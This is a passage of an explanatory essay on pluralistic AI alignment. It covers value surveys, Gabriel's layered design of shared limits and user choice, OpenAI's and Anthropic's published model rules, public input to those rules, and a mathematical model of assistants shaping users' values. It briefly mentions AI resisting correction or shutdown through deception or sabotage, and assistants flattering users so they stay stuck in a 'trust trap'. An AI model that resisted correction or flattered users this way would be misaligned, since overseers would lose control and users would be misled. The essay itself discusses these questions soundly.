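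These gaps matter because people's values differ between countries. Agarwal and colleagues took 100 survey respondents from each of five countries, and a simple statistical model correctly identified respondents' countries from their answers 89% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. But people in the same country also disagree. In Zhang and colleagues' survey of 15,000 people, drawn from nationally representative samples in five countries, preferences for chatbot responses with traditional or secular values varied widely within each country.

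Including more people doesn't help much if the answers they want aren't available. Zhang and colleagues give the example of people who tell a chatbot that they are struggling with a loss. One person might want comfort that draws on their faith, and another might want a secular response. If all the responses are secular, the religious person's choice won't show that they wanted a religious one. When the researchers generated responses in the usual way, sets of four included one with traditional values only 15% of the time on average. Asking a model for four responses that represented diverse values raised this to 60%.

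PLURAL covers more countries, but indirectly. Its respondents answered survey questions about their values, and language models then generated conversations and predicted which response each person would prefer. The respondents never saw those responses. In a separate test, 176 people from India, Brazil and Japan judged that models trained on this data gave responses more typical of their country's values than other models did. This is some evidence that the predictions represent countries as a whole, but it doesn't show that they represent each respondent correctly.

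### A machine that serves one person

If a machine follows one person's values, only that person's interests count, but someone still has to choose the person. In *AI alignment with humans… but with which humans?* (2022), the psychologist Geoffrey Miller imagines a household robot that serves two parents, an impulsive teenager, a toddler and a grandparent with Alzheimer's. He asks whether the robot should follow whoever bought it, whoever uses it most, or whoever it affects most.

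One reader replied that an AI system for something like traffic lights can follow its buyer, and that the serious worry is about systems that will shape everyone's future. This seems too relaxed even about traffic lights, because they also affect pedestrians who had no part in buying the system. In the household, it would be natural for the robot to take most of its instructions from the parents, but it could still count the interests of the toddler and the grandparent, and refuse to lock the grandparent in a bedroom all day for convenience.

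The same applies to the kidney patient's assistant if the patient has a young daughter. An assistant that gives weight to the daughter's interests only because her mother cares about them will usually look after her if her mother loves her, but if her mother neglects her, the assistant will neglect her too. To protect the daughter, the assistant would have to give weight to her interests for their own sake, even when her mother told it not to.

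## Can shared limits and individual choice be combined?

In a layered design, a group of people, or an institution acting for them, sets limits that no user can change, and each user decides what the machine does within those limits. For example, an assistant that protects a young daughter from her mother's neglect can still do most of what the mother asks, such as booking the mother's appointments and writing her letters, and refuse only the instructions that would harm the child.

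A design that combines shared limits with individual choice is a compromise in which most people's judgment would govern some questions and the user's judgment would govern others. Designers then have to decide which questions each should govern.

### Why people might accept shared limits

Gabriel proposes a layered design because he finds a fault in each simpler goal. A machine that follows instructions literally could give users results they didn't want, as happened to King Midas when he asked for everything he touched to turn to gold. A machine that acts on the user's intentions avoids this, but it would also help carry out a cruel plan. A machine that serves the user's interests needs some way to weigh them against other people's. Gabriel would instead let people direct the machine within a framework of moral principles. He compares this to Mill's harm principle, which leaves people free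 to act as they wish unless they would harm someone else.

The principles have to come from somewhere. Gabriel takes from the philosopher John Rawls the idea that reasonable people will go on disagreeing about morality, however much evidence and argument they share. Even a designer who had found the true moral theory couldn't convince everyone of it, and building it into a powerful machine would impose it on people who reject it. Gabriel therefore calls alignment a political problem, not a metaphysical one. Designers should look for principles that people with different moralities can accept, and he considers three ways to find them:

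| Source of the principles | How it works | A difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Overlapping consensus | Look for principles that people already accept for different reasons, such as human rights | The most widely accepted rights forbid certain acts but give little guidance on what to do |
| Veil of ignorance | Ask what people would choose if they didn't know their own beliefs or place in society | They would probably choose different principles for different kinds of AI |
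| Democratic process | Let people discuss the principles and vote on them | Someone has to decide who takes part and how they vote |

A Catholic who thinks the body is sacred and a utilitarian who wants people to trust hospitals could, for different reasons, both support a rule against taking organs without consent. They might still disagree about whether a patient's age should count, so a hospital would need some other way to settle that.

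Iason Gabriel and Geoff Keeling's *A Matter of Principle?* (2025) develops this into an account of alignment as the fair treatment of claims. It criticises two common goals for AI, to follow human intentions and to be helpful, honest and harmless. Gabriel and Keeling argue that both give too little guidance when a system affects several parties, and that neither adequately addresses the need to justify the system's behaviour to the people it affects. They would instead align AI with principles that come from fair processes and can vary with context.

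Suppose a husband's assistant uses his wife's private messages to help him win an argument. His instruction explains what the assistant did, but it gives her no reason to accept it. A rule about private messages that both spouses had reason to support, and that protected his messages too, might give her one, even if she disliked the result. On this account, the assistant needs a justification she could reasonably accept, whether or not she actually agrees. The account also depends on what makes a process fair, and people disagree about that too.

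### Personalising a model within bounds

Researchers in pluralistic alignment want AI to reflect the variety of people's values instead of an average. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024), by Taylor Sorensen and colleagues, distinguishes three ways to do this. If a user asks whether to tell a dying relative the truth, a model could present several reasonable answers, answer from an outlook the user has chosen, or give each answer as often as people in some population would. Answering from a chosen outlook gives the user the most control and is the most natural to combine with shared limits.

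*What Do People Actually Want From AI?* summarises a proposal called "personalisation within bounds", under which people could tune a model to their liking as long as they didn't break certain community values or rules. It also offers some evidence that people think this way. In their own descriptions of how an AI system should behave, many of PRISM's participants distinguished what it should do by default from what it should do if asked. Most of the values they mentioned came up in fewer than a quarter of the answers. Truthfulness was the exception, at 49%, although people meant different things by it.

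A default is useful when people disagree, because someone who dislikes it can change it. But some participants wanted guardrails, which restrict what a model will do, and others rejected them. Defaults can't resolve that disagreement, because a guardrail that any user can switch off doesn't protect anyone from that user. The answers averaged only about 40 words, so they may show what came to mind first more than what people would defend after thinking about it.

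### How OpenAI and Anthropic rank the people involved

Two AI companies have published layered rules for their models. OpenAI calls its rules the Model Spec, and on 29 October 2026 it reorganised them around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI sets the boundaries, developers (the businesses that build products on the model) direct their applications within those boundaries, and users direct the model's work within the limits set by both.

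In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) compared the new version with the old one and found this chain of command essentially unchanged. The Spec is still the only source of top-level rules. Below those are principles that a user can explicitly override, and weaker guidelines that the model can set aside when the context suggests the user wants something else.

OpenAI explains in *our approach to the model spec* that it doesn't want its models to pursue the good of humanity on their own initiative. If it trained them to obey only instructions it considered good for society, it would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". OpenAI already makes some moral judgments when it writes the limits, but those limits cover far fewer questions than a general view of what is good for society, so its explanation is somewhat convincing.

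Anthropic's constitution for its model Claude, published in January 2026, also ranks the company, developers and users in roughly that order of trust. The main difference is that it leaves more to the model. It absolutely prohibits a few things, such as helping to make biological weapons, and otherwise relies heavily on Claude's judgment. Anthropic's reason, quoted in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), is that rules "fail to anticipate every situation". Claude may refuse an unethical request even from Anthropic, though it shouldn't use deception or sabotage to resist being corrected or shut down.

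| | OpenAI's Model Spec | Anthropic's constitution |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Directs the product within OpenAI's limits | Gets roughly the trust an employee gives a manager, within Anthropic's limits |
| User | Directs the work within both sets of limits, and can change many defaults | Gets somewhat less trust, but has protections that the developer can't remove |
| Third parties | Give no binding instructions, but the model should consider foreseeable harm to them | Give no binding instructions, but the model should weigh their interests and be honest with them |
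| Wider moral opinion | The model should follow relevant social and professional norms by default | The model should have a strong default towards norms that most people share |
| Choices left to the model | What people mean, when to warn them or ask, and how to apply general rules | The same, and how to weigh most ethical considerations against each other |

Neither company simply follows majority opinion. In both documents it influences the defaults, while the company decides what is absolutely forbidden.

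The companies also limit how far a model may act on its guess about what a user would want on reflection. Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI's example of an angry email that the user might later regret sending. The model can point this out, but it shouldn't treat its prediction "as a decision the user has already made". An assistant could handle Lynne's appointment the same way.

Both documents describe how the companies want their models to behave, but the models may behave differently. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) quotes OpenAI's warning that the models in its products "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec".

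### Asking the public about the rules

If limits are supposed to be shared, companies have some reason to ask outsiders what those limits should be. In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project asked roughly 1,000 American adults to propose rules for an AI model and vote on each other's proposals. The participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers built a constitution from statements that had support across different groups of voters, and about half of its ideas overlapped with those in Anthropic's own constitution.

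They then trained one model on each constitution. The two models performed similarly on language and math tests, but the one trained on the public's version showed less social bias. Anthropic later added a principle on disability rights from this exercise to the constitution for its Claude 3 models. Only Americans took part in the exercise, though people in other countries also use those models.

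OpenAI's collective alignment survey, published in August 2025, asked more than 1,000 people in various countries to rank several possible replies to each prompt, on topics where people's values differ, and to explain their rankings. OpenAI then had a model rank the same replies by the Model Spec and compared its rankings with the participants'. The two mostly agreed. OpenAI turned the disagreements into proposed changes to the Spec and adopted some of the changes. It put off one that would have allowed more erotic writing for adults, and rejected one that would have allowed more political content tailored to particular groups, because of the risk of targeted persuasion on a large scale.

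That rejection may have been right, since people who rank a few replies may not be thinking about what happens when a campaign sends ten million of them. But it shows that the survey advised OpenAI without binding it. People also can't show that they would remove a limit if every reply they are offered respects it, as with the grieving user who was offered only secular replies.

### A kidney, a car and a family quarrel

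The right division between shared limits and individual choice depends on who else is affected.

| | Who is affected | Who should set the limits | Who chooses within them | What remains unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kidney ranking | Patients on the list and their families | Lawmakers and a public body that includes patients | The surgeon on medical questions, and each patient on whether to accept a kidney | What to do when patients have nearly equal claims |
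| Driving style | Passengers, other road users, and people who live with the pollution | Lawmakers and safety regulators | The passenger | Small harms that add up |
| Help in a family quarrel | The user and the relatives | Lawmakers, and the company where the law is silent | The user | How strongly to put the relatives' side |

A kidney ranking leaves little room for one person's moral views. Suppose the policy forbids the use of race but lets each surgeon decide how much age matters. Then whether the 25-year-old or the 70-year-old gets the kidney can depend on which surgeon is on call. The patients' claim to equal treatment matters much more than the surgeon's freedom, so the policy should settle how age counts. The surgeon can still judge whether the kidney is healthy enough for a particular patient, and the patient can still turn it down.

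When the policy leaves two patients nearly equal, the hospital could use a lottery. *The Fair Treatment of Unequal Claims*, a talk that starts from Gabriel's idea of fair procedures, argues for putting some randomness into algorithmic decisions. It draws on the philosopher John Broome's view that fairness requires respecting claims in proportion to their strength. If a transplant would give Ada 12 more years and Ben 8, and years gained measure the strength of their claims, a weighted lottery would give Ada a 60% chance and Ben 40%. Over 100 such pairs, the lottery would add an average of 1,040 years of life, compared with 1,200 if the hospital always chose the patient who would gain more. That loss of 160 years seems large. But if the patients would gain 10 years and 9.5, the loss would be only about 24 years over 100 pairs, so a hospital could reasonably save lotteries for close cases.

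A car has more room for personal taste. A passenger can choose gentle or brisk acceleration, within limits on speed and the distance to cyclists. Passengers shouldn't choose whom the car protects in a crash, because they would be tempted to free-ride. Choices within the limits can still add up to a harm that nobody chose. If a brisk style used 13% more energy per mile, roughly the variation in the study that Seth Baum cites, and half of all passengers chose it, the cars' total energy use would rise by 6.5%. Regulators could charge for the extra energy, which would leave the choice to passengers but make them pay for part of its effect on others.

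The quarrel is the hardest case to divide between shared limits and individual choice. Suppose Dan asks his assistant to write to his sister Maria, telling her to look after their father because that is a daughter's duty. The assistant shouldn't threaten her, invent facts or reveal something she told it in confidence. It could point out to Dan that Maria has a job and two children, and ask what he plans to do himself. This is a better default than praising his letter, because agreeable advice can make people less willing to make amends. If he still wants to send it, both companies' rules would probably allow the assistant to help.

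Some families would find Dan's view of daughters ordinary and others would find it sexist, so a company that forbade the letter would impose one side of that disagreement on his family. Allowing it means Maria may have to deal with a letter she finds insulting, but she can refuse what Dan asks, which is a good reason to let Dan decide whether to send it. If he told the assistant to cut off payments to Maria from their father's bank account until she agreed, she couldn't just say no, so a shared limit should protect her.

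### Is the boundary itself a contested moral judgment?

Anyone who sets a limit to prevent harm has to decide what counts as harm. Petra thinks that looking at a nude painting would harm Luis, and he thinks it would do her good. A designer who chooses a limit that protects people only from violence and fraud rejects Petra's view. So layering individual choice on top of shared limits doesn't remove moral disagreement, and a designer can't defend it as neutral.

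Its defenders can reply that people need to agree on much less. Dan and Maria will probably never agree about what daughters owe their fathers, but both can accept that an assistant shouldn't forge a letter from their doctor. Sen's paradox shows that letting each person control their own phone can conflict with a preference they all share, but people can also agree to accept that conflict. This reply works best when the limits are few and specific.

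The case for shared limits is weaker when people agree only on words. Gabriel discusses a review of 84 sets of AI ethics guidelines that found convergence on five principles, including justice and privacy, but substantial disagreement about what the principles meant and how to apply them. In *Full-Stack Alignment*, Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) raise a related worry that written specifications and constitutions don't show how to reason from a value to a new case. For instance, an automated moderator that applies a rule against slurs might ban members of a minority who have reclaimed one. Edelman and colleagues propose representing values in a way that records why people hold them and how they relate to each other, but describe this approach as still mostly theoretical.

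Users can change a default they dislike, but if they disagree with a limit, they have to accept it or find another system. This is a reason to keep limits few, though the risk to other people can outweigh it. For example, if people disagree about whether an assistant may help someone secretly track a partner's phone, the partner has more to lose from a missing limit than the user has from an unnecessary one.

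People can also agree on a limit that is wrong. A shared limit that Swiss men drew up in 1959 might have kept women out of national politics. Gabriel warns against tying AI too closely to present-day morality, because people in the past accepted serious injustices and we may be doing the same. A fair procedure would therefore let people, including those a limit excludes or burdens, challenge it, and would review the limit even when most people are content with it.

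### Should companies draw it?

AI companies currently set many of the limits, and not only for moral reasons. In the previous version of the Model Spec, OpenAI (2025) listed protecting the company from legal and reputational harm among its goals. A company with that goal might make its model refuse to discuss something merely embarrassing, yet tolerate a less visible harm to a user's relatives. Private industry also wrote the largest share of the 84 guidelines, and Africa, Central Asia, and South and Central America had little part in them.

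Good written rules may not be enough if the company's incentives conflict with them. Edelman and colleagues describe how a person's wish for meaningful connection becomes a measure of engagement for a recommendation system, daily active users for the company that runs it, and quarterly revenue for investors. At each step, information about what the person wanted disappears. They conclude that both the institutions and the AI systems need aligning.

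A company can answer that publishing its rules at least lets others criticise them. Mowshowitz, for example, objects that OpenAI has removed guidance about loving humanity and treated it as a matter of style. Dissatisfied users can also switch to another assistant. But competition between companies mostly protects the people who choose the product, and Maria can't switch Dan's assistant.

In an essay for the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, Gabriel argues that AI systems used in important social institutions must meet a standard of public justification and support citizens' rights, with particular attention to their effects on the worst-off. This standard clearly covers a kidney ranking but not an assistant's sense of humour. So it seems reasonable to let companies decide matters of tone, while lawmakers and public bodies set the limits that protect people who never agreed to the product's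 terms. Edelman and colleagues note that democratic feedback and regulation can take years or decades, while the technology changes quickly. Companies will therefore often have to set the first limits, and should be ready to replace them with public ones.

### Do assistants change the values they follow?

A layered design assumes that the user's choices are her own. If her assistant gradually shapes what she values, it may end up following values it helped create. Tomašev and colleagues study this with a mathematical model in which everyone has a personal assistant and society's norms keep changing.

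Each person's values *V* change under two main forces. Experience pulls them towards *E*, the values that would suit current conditions, and the assistant pulls them towards *M*, its record of what the person used to value. The assistant updates this record as it learns. For one person, ignoring the influence of friends and random changes,

$$\dot V=\alpha(M-V)+w(E-V),\qquad \dot M=\lambda(V-M)$$

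Here a dot means the rate of change, *α* is the strength of the assistant's pull, *w* is how quickly the person learns from experience, and *λ* is how quickly the assistant updates. If *E* moves at a constant speed *v*, the assistant's record ends up trailing the person by *v*/*λ*. It therefore pulls her back with strength *αv*/*λ*. To keep moving at speed *v* despite this, she has to be far enough behind *E* for experience to pull her forward harder:

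$$\text{lag}=\frac{v}{w}\left(1+\frac{\alpha}{\lambda}\right)$$

With *w* set to 0.05, the default in the simulations, this formula gives the following lags:

| | Pull (*α*) | Updating speed (*λ*) | Steps behind current conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No influence from the assistant | 0 | Any | 20 |
| Default settings | 0.1 | 0.1 | 40 |
| Strong pull | 0.4 | 0.1 | 100 |
| Strong pull, faster updating | 0.4 | 0.4 | 40 |

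The person may not notice that she is falling behind. In the model, people use an assistant less when its record of their values seems wrong, but the gap between the person and the record is *v*/*λ* however strong the pull is. The person and the record can therefore fall behind together while she continues to trust the assistant. Tomašev and colleagues call this a trust trap, and flattery makes the trap harder to escape by hiding the gap. When they simulated 1,000 people facing sudden changes in norms, people took longer to recover if the pull was stronger.

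These results follow from the assumption that an assistant pulls people towards their old values, and they don't show that real assistants do this. The paper cites experiments in which writing with an opinionated language model shifted people's views, and in which short conversations with AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories by 20% on average for at least two months. These experiments are good evidence that AI can change minds, but they show it moving people towards new views. An assistant could just as well introduce its user to ideas she would never otherwise have encountered.

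The model also treats *E* as the right place for values to be. For a Swiss man who opposed women's suffrage in 1959, falling behind changing norms would have been a moral failure. In a country that was becoming crueller, an assistant that reminded people of their old values might protect them. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, which affects one of their remedies: weakening the assistant's pull whenever its user's values don't fit current conditions. Such an assistant would also have done less to help an early campaigner for women's suffrage keep her views, because they didn't fit the conditions of her time.

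Faster updating avoids that problem because it makes the assistant follow the user rather than society. But an assistant that updates too fast could mistake what a user says during a bad week for a lasting change in values. It could instead check with the user. If Dan wrote two years ago that family duty mattered more to him than anything, his assistant could ask whether he still thinks so before relying on that in a letter to Maria. It could also let him see and correct what it has recorded.

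Shared limits can also change people's values. When Tomašev and colleagues added values set by the developer, those values drew different communities towards the same centre, even if the communities had little influence on each other. A narrow rule against threats would presumably have little of this effect. A company that trained millions of assistants to favour one view of what daughters owe their fathers could have a much larger effect, even if it let every user change the setting, because many people never change a default.
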